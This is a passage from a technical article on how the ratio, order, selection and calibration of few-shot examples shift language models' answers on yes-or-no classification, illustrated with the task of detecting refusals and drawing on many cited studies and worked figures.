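| 1:3 | no | +0.35 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 79% |
| 1:3 | yes | +0.05 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 80% |
| 2:2 | no | +0.15 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 2:2 | yes | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3:1 | no | −0.05 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 3:1 | yes | −0.35 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 79% |

Accuracy changes by at most about one percentage point, while the false-positive rate rises from 12% to 31%. Between the 1:3 and 3:1 prompts, c falls by 0.55 on average across all patterns. Among runs with the same last example, it falls by 0.40, so the remaining 0.15 comes from recency.

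Real results will be less regular. The two lopsided ratios may not move c equally far from its value at 2:2, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an effect in only one direction for a model that grades other models' answers. The change in c will also vary between draws. A simple check is to compute it separately for each of the ten draws. If it has the same sign in all ten, chance is an unlikely explanation, since ten coin flips all match only once in 512 tries on average.

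If the model's bias toward one answer (c) changes but its ability to tell yes cases from no cases (d′) does not, the evaluator can keep the 2:2 ratio and average results over orders that end in yes and orders that end in no. A change in d′ suggests that the model needs more examples of one kind to learn the rule. In that case, adding examples of both kinds is better than skewing the ratio, because it supplies the missing examples without also biasing the model toward one answer.

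## Choosing which cases to show

An evaluator who has settled on two yes and two no examples still has to pick them. A pool of 50 labelled refusals and 50 other replies allows about 1.5 million such sets, before counting different orders. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on film reviews with five random example sets. Four gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%. Some of that gap may come from the label ratio and the order, which random draws also change.

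### How an example moves the line

For the ideal learner that He and colleagues describe, the content of the examples matters even when there are as many yes examples as no examples. Each example pulls the learner's estimate of the yes centre or the no centre toward itself, and when the numbers are equal, the line between yes and no lies halfway between the two estimates.

Suppose a single scale measures how refusal-like a reply is. Compliant replies centre on −1 and refusals centre on +1. The learner starts with the correct estimate of each centre, then sees one example of each kind and gives it the same weight as the estimate for that kind.

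| Refusal shown | Other reply shown | Estimated centres | Line between yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical (+1) | typical (−1) | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| very blunt (+3) | typical (−1) | +2 and −1 | +0.5 |
| typical (+1) | near miss (0) | +1 and −0.5 | +0.25 |
| near miss (0) | typical (−1) | +0.5 and −1 | −0.25 |
| near miss (0) | near miss (0) | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |

A very blunt example of a refusal shifts the learner's standard toward bluntness, so it stops counting mild refusals as refusals. The learner also answers yes less often when the example of a non-refusal is a near miss, meaning a reply that resembles a refusal but complies. With a near miss on each side, the dividing line between yes and no returns to 0, but the learner becomes less confident about every item because the centres of the two groups are closer together.

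Example texts can shift a model's answers even without labels. *Seeing the Unseen* tested Mistral-7B with 32 examples of online posts and search results, some illicit promotion and some benign. The model wrongly flagged 8% of the benign test items when the examples were labeled and 42% when they weren't. Without labels, it also did worse overall than with no examples.

### Blunt refusals and near misses

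Real replies differ in many ways at once, so an example also affects which features the model uses to classify them. If a prompt shows "I can't help with that" as a refusal and a lentil recipe as a non-refusal, the two differ in length, tone, subject and opening words, and a model could use any of these to tell them apart. It would probably have labeled "I can't help with that" a refusal without the example, so the example mostly shows it the answer format.

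A matched pair leaves fewer possibilities:

```
Reply: "I'm not a tax adviser, and you should check this with one.
That said, you can deduct the full cost of the desk this year."
Does this reply refuse the user's request? No

Reply: "I'm not a tax adviser, and you should check this with one.
For that reason, I'd rather not say whether you can deduct the desk."
Does this reply refuse the user's request? Yes
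```

Both replies have 25 words, the same subject and the same opening. The first expresses doubts but then complies, while the second provides nothing the user asked for. Together they should teach the model that a disclaimer doesn't make a reply a refusal. If the first reply were paired with a blunt refusal instead, the model might learn that any polite reply counts as compliance, and would miss soft refusals.

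*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces the idea of teaching with near misses to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on how a program can learn a concept. The paper finds that plausible wrong answers are much more effective in training than other wrong answers. During one phase of training, an additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. These results come from training, so they may not carry over to examples in a prompt.

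The closest evidence from prompts is the Turkish idiom test by Karakaş and Şimşek. Every "no" example in their prompts was a near miss, meaning a sentence that used the same verb literally. Half of the negative test sentences were also near misses, and the rest were unrelated. With one pair of examples per verb pattern, Qwen2.5-14B rejected all 49 near misses, up from 42 without examples, but it still failed to recognize about half of the real idioms. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted 13 near misses and 5 unrelated sentences. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 35 near misses and 26 unrelated sentences, so its lean toward yes extended beyond near misses.

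So near-miss examples didn't reliably teach the models to reject near misses. The results don't show whether unrelated negatives would have done worse, because none of the prompts used them. A direct test would change only the no examples and keep the yes examples, the ratio and the order fixed, but no one seems to have run it. There is more evidence about prompts that show only one answer, which did badly in *In-Context Fixation*. Near misses should therefore replace some of the ordinary no examples, and the yes examples should stay.

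### Random and typical examples

The simplest method is to draw yes and no examples at random from a labelled pool, in a fixed ratio, and to use the same set for every test item. The average score over several draws measures how well the model does with an ordinary prompt.

A small random set will leave out some kinds of case entirely. *Seeing the Unseen* measured the effect of such gaps by removing all examples of one category of illicit promotion, such as gambling or drugs, and testing the model on that category. For more than half of the 12 categories, performance dropped by less than 6%. A model can often extend a rule to cases the prompt doesn't show, but an evaluator can't assume it will for every kind of refusal.

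Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, picked typical examples automatically, rather than by hand, and tested them on 12 models. They sorted the labelled texts into ten clusters and showed the models the text nearest the centre of each. On average, these examples did no better than ten random ones. F1 was 46.3 with typical examples and 49.6 with random ones for detecting offensive posts, 43.9 and 42.9 for judging the mood of tweets, and 66.1 and 66.0 for recognising occupations from biographies.

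One example per class can also be too few. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), five Llama models sorted sentences into arguments for a position, arguments against it and non-arguments. Showing the models one example of each usually did not improve their zero-shot scores.

A hand-picked set of examples suits a benchmark because it is easy to publish and reuse. But with only one set, readers can't tell whether the examples happened to favour a particular model.

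### Nearest neighbours of the test item

The methods so far give every test item the same examples. Liu and colleagues instead chose new examples for each item, in three steps:

1. An encoder, a smaller language model, turns every labelled text and the test item into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A program measures the distance from the test item to each labelled text.
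3. The closest few texts go into the prompt with their answers.

Liu and colleagues used this method to have GPT-3 classify 25,000 film reviews, giving it three examples with each review, all drawn from a different set of reviews. Accuracy averaged 87.95% with random examples and reached 91.99% with the nearest ones. GPT-3 can't have gained by copying their labels, because a majority vote of the three retrieved labels was right only 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

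GPT-3's accuracy rose to 93.43% with an encoder that had already been trained on film-review sentiment, but the vote alone now scored 92.46%. A reader who saw only the 93.43% couldn't tell how much of that accuracy came from GPT-3.

Retrieved labels can raise a score through response bias alone. Take the model from the first section, which is right on 80% of both kinds of item. Suppose most of the retrieved labels match the correct answer for 80% of the test items, and a majority of either label shifts c by 0.4 toward that answer. The true-positive rate becomes

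0.8 × Φ(0.84 + 0.4) + 0.2 × Φ(0.84 − 0.4) = 0.85,

and the false-positive rate falls to 0.15. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, although the model is no better at judging replies. If the labels matched only half the time, the same bias would lower accuracy to 78%. Retrieving the two nearest refusals and the two nearest other replies keeps the ratio even for every item and so removes this effect.

Retrieval helps less as the number of examples in the prompt grows. *Seeing the Unseen* compared random selection with retrieval by shared words and by embeddings for deciding whether a text was illicit promotion. With Mistral-7B, both retrieval methods beat random selection most clearly at eight examples or fewer, where the random sets also gave the least stable scores. The gap narrowed from about 32 examples, presumably because a large random set is likely to include some relevant cases.

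Duplicates are a more serious danger for a benchmark. In another experiment in the same study, the prompt contained an exact copy of the test item with its correct answer, among as many as 127 unrelated examples. Three of the four model families stayed almost perfectly accurate. A retriever selects the closest match, so if the pool contains a copy of a test item, the retriever will put the answer in the prompt. The evaluator has to remove copies and close paraphrases from the pool first.

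When examples are chosen separately for each item, the score reflects the model, the retriever and the pool of examples together. This suits a company that will run the whole system. A comparison of models should use the same retriever and pool for all of them, and should report the score from a majority vote of the retrieved examples' labels alongside the models' scores.

### Borderline cases and balanced sets

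The model's own uncertainty can also be used to find near misses. *MarginSel* (Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) first prompts the model, without examples, to list every label that might fit each text in the pool. It then does the same for the test item and selects pool texts for which the model listed the same labels. If the model lists two labels for the test item, the examples are texts for which it listed the same two, shown with their correct answers. Texts with rare labels are more likely to be selected.

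Ambati and colleagues report gains of 2 to 7 points in F1, but these are over random examples, not nearest neighbours. They also made 60 comparisons with nearest neighbours, across four open models, three tasks and five prompt sizes. Borderline examples alone beat nearest neighbours in only 15 of these, while a mixture of borderline and nearest examples did so in 37. For example, when Phi-3 sorted medical abstracts with six examples, F1 was 53.8 with random examples, 60.8 with nearest neighbours, 61.4 with borderline examples and 64.1 with the mixture.

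All three tasks had five classes, so the model's list of possible labels gives a lot of information about which classes it confuses. On a yes-or-no question, the list can only be yes, no or both. An evaluator with access to probabilities could instead pick replies for which the model's probability of yes is near 0.50, but the study doesn't test this.

The method selects examples using each model's own uncertainty, so two models receive different prompts, which makes them harder to compare. An evaluator can avoid this by showing every model the same examples, chosen from replies on which human annotators first disagreed and then settled on an answer.

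In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the real yes-or-no task of deciding whether two software documents, such as a requirement and a test case, belong together. They found it particularly effective to take the labels into account and choose examples that differ from one another.

They scored the models by F2, which gives more weight to finding true links than to avoiding false ones. That suits a task in which people check the proposed links, but F2 can stay the same when response bias changes. In the first section's example with 20% refusals, the shift toward yes lowers accuracy from 80% to 66%, while F2 stays at 0.71. The finding therefore doesn't show whether varied, balanced examples improve discrimination. Such a set still has practical advantages for a benchmark, because it needs no retriever and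 every model can receive the same prompt.

### What an unrepresentative set teaches

A model can learn a rule from its examples that nobody intended. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters 16 examples from two-answer tasks, using the eight longest texts with one answer and the eight shortest with the other. They sorted the test items by length and measured accuracy separately for each answer. The models did worse on items whose length didn't match the examples for the correct answer, such as a short text whose correct answer had appeared only with long texts in the prompt.

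The effect generally appeared at about eight examples and grew stronger with more examples of the same kind. Among the models tested, larger ones were not consistently more resistant. Schoch and Ji chose extreme texts on purpose, but they also found the bias with smaller differences, including in one dataset where the average lengths differed by only about three words.

Refusals are often shorter than answers, so even a random set of examples is likely to contain this pattern. A model that uses length to tell them apart may score higher on a benchmark with the same pattern, but misclassify a long, apologetic refusal or a one-word answer. Breaking the results down by reply length would reveal these errors.

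Examples can also change how a model treats different groups of people. Besides cluster centres, Aguirre and colleagues tested random examples, nearest neighbours and sets that represented the demographic groups. Compared with zero-shot prompting, random examples improved performance about 70% of the time but made the models less fair about 60% of the time. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups in recall, the share of items in a class that the model correctly identifies. On the question "Does this post contain offensive language?", the gap between posts about different racial groups averaged 13 points without examples, 21 with random examples and 18 with a representative set.

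A model can have a small gap between groups and still classify posts badly, since giving nearly every post the same answer treats all groups alike. UL2, an open Google model, had no gap with the cluster-centre examples, but its F1 was 44.4, slightly below that of random guessing.

*The Silent Amplifier* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined which emotions models recognise in sentences about men and women. Without examples, OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With one set of examples, the figures were 88% and 42%. The paper treats this as amplification, but the same examples shrank the gap for anger, from 55% for women and 87% for men to 66% and 57%. The examples therefore partly moved the gap from anger to sadness.

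That set was also an extreme case. Across all the random sets, the model's largest gap for any emotion averaged 18 points. Choosing similar examples reduced this average to 12 points. For the larger OPT-13B, it raised the average from 17 to 21 points, even though accuracy improved from 82% to 87%. Guo and colleagues conclude that an example set that gives high accuracy can still give a large gap. An evaluator who selects examples by accuracy alone won't notice that gap.

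### The best of many sets

Any of these methods can produce several candidate sets, and researchers may be tempted to keep the one with the highest score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, show how much choosing examples by their results can raise a score. They tested a GPT-3 model on GSM8K with eight worked examples, first all together and then one at a time. With all eight in the prompt, the model solved about 60% of the problems. When they gave each problem an example known to lead to the right answer, wherever one existed, it solved about 83%.

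Nobody could use this method on new problems, because it requires knowing the answers. The 83% is the share of problems that the model solved with at least one of the eight examples. On a yes-or-no test, a model that guessed independently each time would get 99.6% of the items right at least once in eight tries.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding more successful examples lowered accuracy on easy problems, which they attribute to interference between examples. But they had chosen the first example because it succeeded, so accuracy started at 100% and could not rise.

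Choosing one set for the whole test inflates the score less, but for the same reason. Suppose a model averages 80% over all possible example sets. The sets differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and luck on the particular test items adds another 2.0 points. Observed scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the evaluator tries several sets and keeps the best, the expected results are:

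| Sets tried | Best score on the test | Same set on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 86.3% | 82.3% |

With 20 sets of examples, the evaluator gains 4.7 points, of which 1.7 are real improvement and 3.0 are luck. A rival model with the same average will appear 4.7 points worse if the evaluator tries only one set with it.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers were presenting their models as learning from a handful of examples while using many more labelled items to choose the wording of the prompt. They tested nine GPT models with five examples and about a dozen possible wordings for each kind of fact. One method chose a wording using only those five examples, by testing how well the model predicted each example from the other four. The wordings chosen this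 way scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording, which the researchers identified from its accuracy on other labelled items.

For most of the models, a prompt chosen using the five examples beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. So a few examples aren't enough to find a good prompt, and a score that depends on a well-chosen prompt also depends on the labelled items used to choose it. Perez and colleagues recommend counting those items as data the method used and reporting every prompt considered.

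Searching for a good set of examples is legitimate if the final test plays no part in the search. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, score candidate sets on separate validation items. Their method predicts a set's score from how similar its examples are to those items and runs the model only on promising sets, which cuts the number of model calls by up to 87%. When a search needs fewer calls, researchers can try more sets, so keeping the test items out of it becomes more important.

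Alturayeif and colleagues split their labelled pairs 4:2:4, using the first part for examples, the second to choose between prompts and the third for the final score. They criticise an earlier study for reporting results on the same data it had used to develop its prompts. With 1,000 labelled replies, the refusal task would have 400 to draw examples from, 200 for choosing among sets of examples and 400 for the test. The winning set's score on the 200 is still inflated, so the evaluator should report only its score on the 400 test replies.

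## Correcting the bias that the prompt leaves

A model may lean toward one answer even when the question is carefully worded and the examples are balanced. If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can estimate this bias and remove it. The usual methods move the probability threshold for counting an answer as yes, and they differ in how they set it.

### Dividing by the answer to "N/A"

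Zhao and colleagues traced GPT-3's biases to the ratio and order of the examples and to the answer words. Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the combined effect by asking the model about an item with no content. They illustrate it with a prompt containing one negative and one positive film comment, each labeled.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the prompt as it is, but put "N/A" where the test item would go.
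2. Record the probability of each answer. Here GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. Without bias, each would get 50%.
3. For every real item, divide the probability of each answer by that answer's probability for "N/A".
4. Choose the answer with the larger result.

Suppose GPT-3 gives a review a 60% chance of being positive. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. With two possible answers, this is the same as raising the threshold for Positive from 0.50 to 0.618, or subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds of Positive for every item.

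Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities for three filler inputs: "N/A", a blank, and the placeholder for a masked word. With four examples in the prompt, correcting with this average raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the 175-billion-parameter version's only from 93.6% to 94.3%. Accuracy also depended on the filler. In a test with one example on the same task, it was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man".

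A prompt template can bias a model's answers even without examples. Liu and Wang (2023), in *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning*, put empty inputs into a film-review template with no examples, and the model gave "positive" a probability of over 90%.

### Random words and real items

An input such as "N/A" can't reveal a bias that comes from the subject matter. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J random English words in a hate-speech task, and it favoured neither answer. When they drew the random words from the task's own tweets, it assigned an average probability of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral". The tweets' vocabulary was enough to bias the model towards "hate", even when the word order made no sense.

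Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore replaces "N/A" with such random texts. The evaluator pools the words of the unlabelled test items, draws 20 random texts of average length and averages the model's probabilities over them:

P̄(yes) = [P(yes | text 1) + ... + P(yes | text 20)] / 20.

The corrected answer is yes if P(yes | item) / P̄(yes) is larger than P(no | item) / P̄(no). On three tweet-classification tasks with eight examples, GPT-3's macro-F1 averaged 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration (the "N/A" correction) and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. For the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, which was also given a task instruction, the averages were 64.1, 56.7 and 68.1, so contextual calibration lowered the score.

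Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, dispensed with artificial inputs. They average over the real test items, without using the correct answers:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of the item − average log-odds of all test items.

Batch calibration needs no extra queries, and the paper that introduced it found that about ten unlabelled items could give a good estimate of the bias. On 13 classification tasks with one example per class, it raised the average score of the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 from 66.2% to 74.4%, and that of the largest from 75.2% to 81.1%. Two other methods lowered the smallest version's average, contextual calibration to 62.4% and domain-context calibration to 65.0%, but raised the largest version's to 77.8% and 76.9% respectively.

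*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses all three methods as one rule, which is to answer yes if the item's log-odds exceed a reference point. *RBCorr* tests a fourth method, which uses labelled items and appears in the last row of the table below.

| Method | Reference point | Extra queries per prompt | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | log-odds for "N/A" and similar fillers | 3 | the fillers favour neither answer |
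| Domain-context calibration | log-odds for random words from the task | 20 | the jumbled words favour neither answer |
| Batch calibration | average log-odds of the test items | 0 | yes and no items are about equally common |
| Balanced labelled set | average log-odds of equal numbers of labelled yes and no items | one per labelled item | the labelled items resemble the test items |

### When "N/A" has a correct answer

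On some questions, an empty input favors one answer. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, which can push the model toward yes. Zhou and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. Calibrating with random words instead of "N/A" lowered it to 65.6%, perhaps because of chance connections between those words and the example in the prompt. Batch calibration raised it slightly, to 82.5%.

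Even a single filler text can bias the correction. Fei and colleagues found that on three sets of reviews, GPT-J favored "positive" after being corrected with "N/A". The model had apparently treated "N/A" as slightly negative, so the correction overcompensated.

The refusal task has a worse version of this problem. The prompt defines a refusal as a reply that supplies none of what the user asked for, so the correct answer for "N/A" is yes. If the model gives "N/A" an 85% chance of being a refusal, contextual calibration treats that reasonable estimate as bias and answers no for every reply that the model rates between 50% and 85%. A jumble of words from other replies doesn't supply what the user asked for either, so the bias has to be estimated from real replies.

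### A test set that is 90% yes

Averaging over real items raises a different problem, because the average depends on how many of the items have yes as the correct answer. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) describes its correction as a shift in the decision threshold and says its main limitation is the assumption that the answers are equally common.

Take the model from the first section, with a d′ of 1.68 and no bias. In units of the spread, its yes items centre on +0.84 and its no items on −0.84. If 900 of 1,000 test items are yes items, the average is

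0.9 × 0.84 − 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.67.

Batch calibration mistakes this average for a lean toward yes and subtracts it, which moves c from 0 to +0.67.

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | Yes answers (900 correct) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (c = 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 740 | 80% |
| Batch calibration (c = +0.67) | 0.57 | 0.06 | 517 | 60% |
| Best for this test set (c = −1.31) | 0.98 | 0.68 | 954 | 92% |

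After the correction, about half of the answers are yes, but accuracy falls by 20 points and balanced accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. At BoolQ's base rate of 62%, the same mistake would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, so moderate imbalance has little effect on accuracy.

The most accurate cut-off for this test set is on the other side of zero. An evaluator who knows the base rate can find it by removing the bias with equal numbers of yes and no items, then adding the log-odds of the base rate, as they would for a prompt with an even label ratio. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) derives this log-odds adjustment from Bayes' rule. The adjustment requires well-calibrated probabilities, and it requires that only the proportions of yes and no items change while the items within each class stay similar.

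### How much bias remains

A correction can raise accuracy and still leave a strong lean, so Reif and Schwartz measured the lean directly in Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. Besides the spread of the class accuracies from the first section, they used a bias score based on probabilities. On a yes-or-no task, it is the distance of the average probability of yes from one half:

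bias score = |p̄(yes) − 0.5|,

where p̄(yes) gives the true yes items and the true no items equal weight. The two measures can disagree sharply. A model that gives every item a 55% chance of yes has a bias score of only 0.05, but it answers yes to everything. Its relative spread is 1.0, because it gets every yes item right and every no item wrong.

Contextual calibration brought little or no improvement across the 279 tasks and made the bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed in instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and strings of random words were rare in these models' training data.

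A newer correction takes its reference point from the prompt's own examples. The evaluator removes one example, asks the model about it with the others still in place, and repeats this for each example. The evaluator then averages the probabilities separately for the yes examples and the no examples, and uses the average of those two results as the reference point. With eight or 16 examples, this method gave more accurate and less biased answers than both older corrections, though considerable bias remained on some tasks.

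This method is less reliable when the prompt contains few examples. If there are two yes and two no examples, removing any one leaves a two-to-one ratio. These imbalances cancel out only if an extra yes example and an extra no example have equally strong effects.

*RBCorr* provides a newer comparison, including a labelled set with equal numbers of yes and no items. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B with two examples in the prompt:

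| Task and model version | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | Balanced labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, base | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic, instruction-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension, base | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Reading comprehension, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things, base | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
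| Properties of things, instruction-tuned | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations, base | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Everyday situations, instruction-tuned | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

On reading comprehension, the base model gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions, which hid most of what it could do. The instruction-tuned version had less bias to remove and gained about 2 points from the correction. Batch calibration had an advantage in this comparison because every test set was balanced.

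A correction also has to be re-estimated whenever the set-up changes. *RBCorr* found that a correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases when moved to another prompt or to another model in the same family, and in 22% of cases when moved to another dataset.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, had less success with these methods. They asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts did, but without correction the models answered yes to fewer than 15% or more than 85% of them in 11 of 24 set-ups. Contextual calibration reduced the number of such set-ups to 10, and batch calibration raised it to 12.

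One possible reason batch calibration could leave such extreme yes-rates on a balanced test is that it subtracts the mean log-odds, not the median. If nine items have log-odds of +1.1 and a tenth has −8.9, the mean is +0.1, and subtracting it still leaves nine yes answers out of ten. Subtracting the median would give equal numbers of yes and no answers, but it assumes a balanced test set even more strictly.

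### Setting the threshold on labelled items

With labelled development items, the evaluator can choose the threshold directly, without having to assume that any input is neutral. The evaluator runs the fixed prompt on these items, calculates each item's probability of yes from the two answer words, and tries a range of thresholds. They then keep the threshold with the best result fixed for the test.

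*Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) applies this procedure to medical models that accept images, and finds that the default threshold of 0.50 is often not the best. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models judged each option of a question separately, and a question counted as correct only if every option was judged correctly. The best threshold was below 0.50 for six of nine combinations of model and dataset, and 0.13 or lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Choosing the threshold by F1 instead gave different values, such as 0.25 rather than 0.35 in one case, so the evaluator should choose the measure before looking for the threshold.

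For a benchmark that compares models, balanced accuracy is a sensible measure for choosing the threshold, because with plain accuracy the threshold would depend on the development set's base rate. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) used Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is highest at the same threshold as balanced accuracy. Many of its best thresholds were close to 0 or 1, because the models gave most items extreme probabilities. Such thresholds are easier to handle in log-odds, where 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9.

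Correcting the bias doesn't take many labelled items. Suppose the evaluator sets the cut-off halfway between the average log-odds of 50 items labelled yes and 50 labelled no. The standard error of that midpoint is 0.1 of the standard deviation within each group. For a model with a d′ of 1.68, an error of that size lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. This fits with *RBCorr*, which found that using more than about 100 labelled items added little.

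Zhou and colleagues also tried a version of batch calibration that uses labels. It scales the correction by a factor, where 0 means no correction and 1 the full correction, and picks the factor that works best on 128 labelled items per class. This raised the small PaLM 2's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. With two possible answers, changing the factor only moves the threshold, so an evaluator with that many labels could set the threshold directly.

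### Averaging over orders

Averaging a model's answers over several orders of the examples removes some of the bias and doesn't require labels or the model's probabilities. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) runs each test item with 20 random orders of ten examples, or all 24 orders of four, and takes a majority vote over the answers.

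If probabilities are available, the evaluator can average the log-odds of "yes" across orders instead of taking a vote. An item with log-odds of +0.6 in one order and −0.2 in another averages +0.2, so the answer is yes, whereas a vote would tie. Averaging can also improve discrimination, because reordering shifts items by different amounts and some of those shifts cancel. The resulting score describes the combined classifier. It may be higher than the average accuracy of the separate runs, which is the typical score of a single prompt.

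Averaging over example orders does not remove a bias that is present in every order. If the bias is +1.0 when the last example is a yes and +0.2 when it is a no, the average is still +0.6. The remaining bias could come from the answer words, the subject matter or the particular examples. Li and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across orders and 2.6 points across example sets. These figures suggest that accuracy would still differ by about 2 points between sets after averaging over every order.

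Averaging over orders of the examples can be combined with the other corrections, but each order needs its own reference point. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) does the same for the order of the answer options, making a separate "N/A" query for each order.

### Models without probabilities, and models that reason first

Some interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025) looks for both answers among the top 20 and, if one is missing, gives the other a probability of 1. All such items then score exactly 0 or 1, and no threshold can separate items with the same score. Their log-odds are also infinite, which makes batch calibration impossible.

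If the interface returns only text, the evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on. Thirteen yes answers out of 20 give an estimated probability of yes of 0.65, with a standard error of 0.11. The evaluator can then set a threshold on labelled items as before, but this takes 20 times as many model calls. Asking the model to state a probability takes fewer calls, but stated estimates did worse than token probabilities on most of the datasets in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*.

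With a benchmark's answer key, an evaluator can also correct the score without changing any answers. The evaluator calculates d′ from the true-positive and false-positive rates of the parsed answers. Without a lean, the model's balanced accuracy would be Φ(d′/2). For the model that leaned toward yes in the first section, the rates of 0.925 and 0.405 give a d′ of 1.68 and a corrected balanced accuracy of 80%, up from 76%. The corrected score is an estimate because the formula assumes that the two bell curves have equal width, which Cacioli's measurements on small models contradict.

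The evaluator should correct the bias separately for each dataset. Patel and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, using only its written answers. Without examples, it answered yes to 52% of all items, close to the true 50%, but the rates on the four datasets were 92%, 86%, 18% and 11%. The opposite biases cancelled out, so a correction based on the overall rate would have changed almost nothing.

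Reasoning models add a difficulty because they answer after writing a long text. *System1-Arena* (2026) reads the probabilities of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model after its reasoning message. By then the model has usually settled on an answer, so the probability is likely to be near 0 or 1 even if another run would have reached the opposite answer. An "N/A" query doesn't help much, since the model may reason that there is nothing to judge. Repeated sampling avoids both problems because each run includes fresh reasoning.

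Another option is to switch off reasoning, if the model allows it. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) found that models checking a text classifier's output did better when they answered with a single token than when they reasoned first. It also sent items with uncertain probabilities to human annotators. This is useful for labelling data, but in a benchmark it would remove the hardest items from the score.

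Correcting the probabilities while the model writes has worked poorly so far. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* tested this on models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and the correction repaired only 4 of 96 conditions.

The tests from 2025 and 2026 that directly compare contextual and batch calibration use open models of modest size, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Comparable tests on the frontier models of 2026 are lacking, and several of those models don't expose the probabilities that the methods need.

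### What a corrected score measures

An uncorrected score measures how well the model performs with the prompt as it stands, while a corrected score measures how well it separates yes items from no items once someone has adjusted the threshold. Suppose one model has a balanced accuracy of 76% and leans strongly toward yes, and another has 78% and no lean. Correction raises the first to 80% and leaves the second at 78%. A company should choose the first model if it will tune the threshold and the second if it will use the prompt unchanged.

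Even the corrected score depends on a choice of base rate. Balanced accuracy treats both classes as equally common, as do the other class-averaged measures discussed in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (2020). That suits a comparison of skill, but detecting refusals when they make up 5% of replies requires a different threshold.

Batch calibration makes an item's answer depend on the rest of the test set. If a benchmark's maintainers add 200 easy items whose answer is no, the average log-odds of yes fall and the answers to some old items change from no to yes, although the model and the prompt are the same. A score corrected this way applies only to that version of the test set. A threshold set on separate labelled items doesn't depend on the test set.

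Evaluators who apply a correction should report accuracy, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate both before and after it, because accuracy can stay the same while the other two change. At BoolQ's base rate, correcting the model that leaned toward yes halves its false-positive rate but leaves its accuracy at 80%.

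## Examples in the prompt of a model that grades other models

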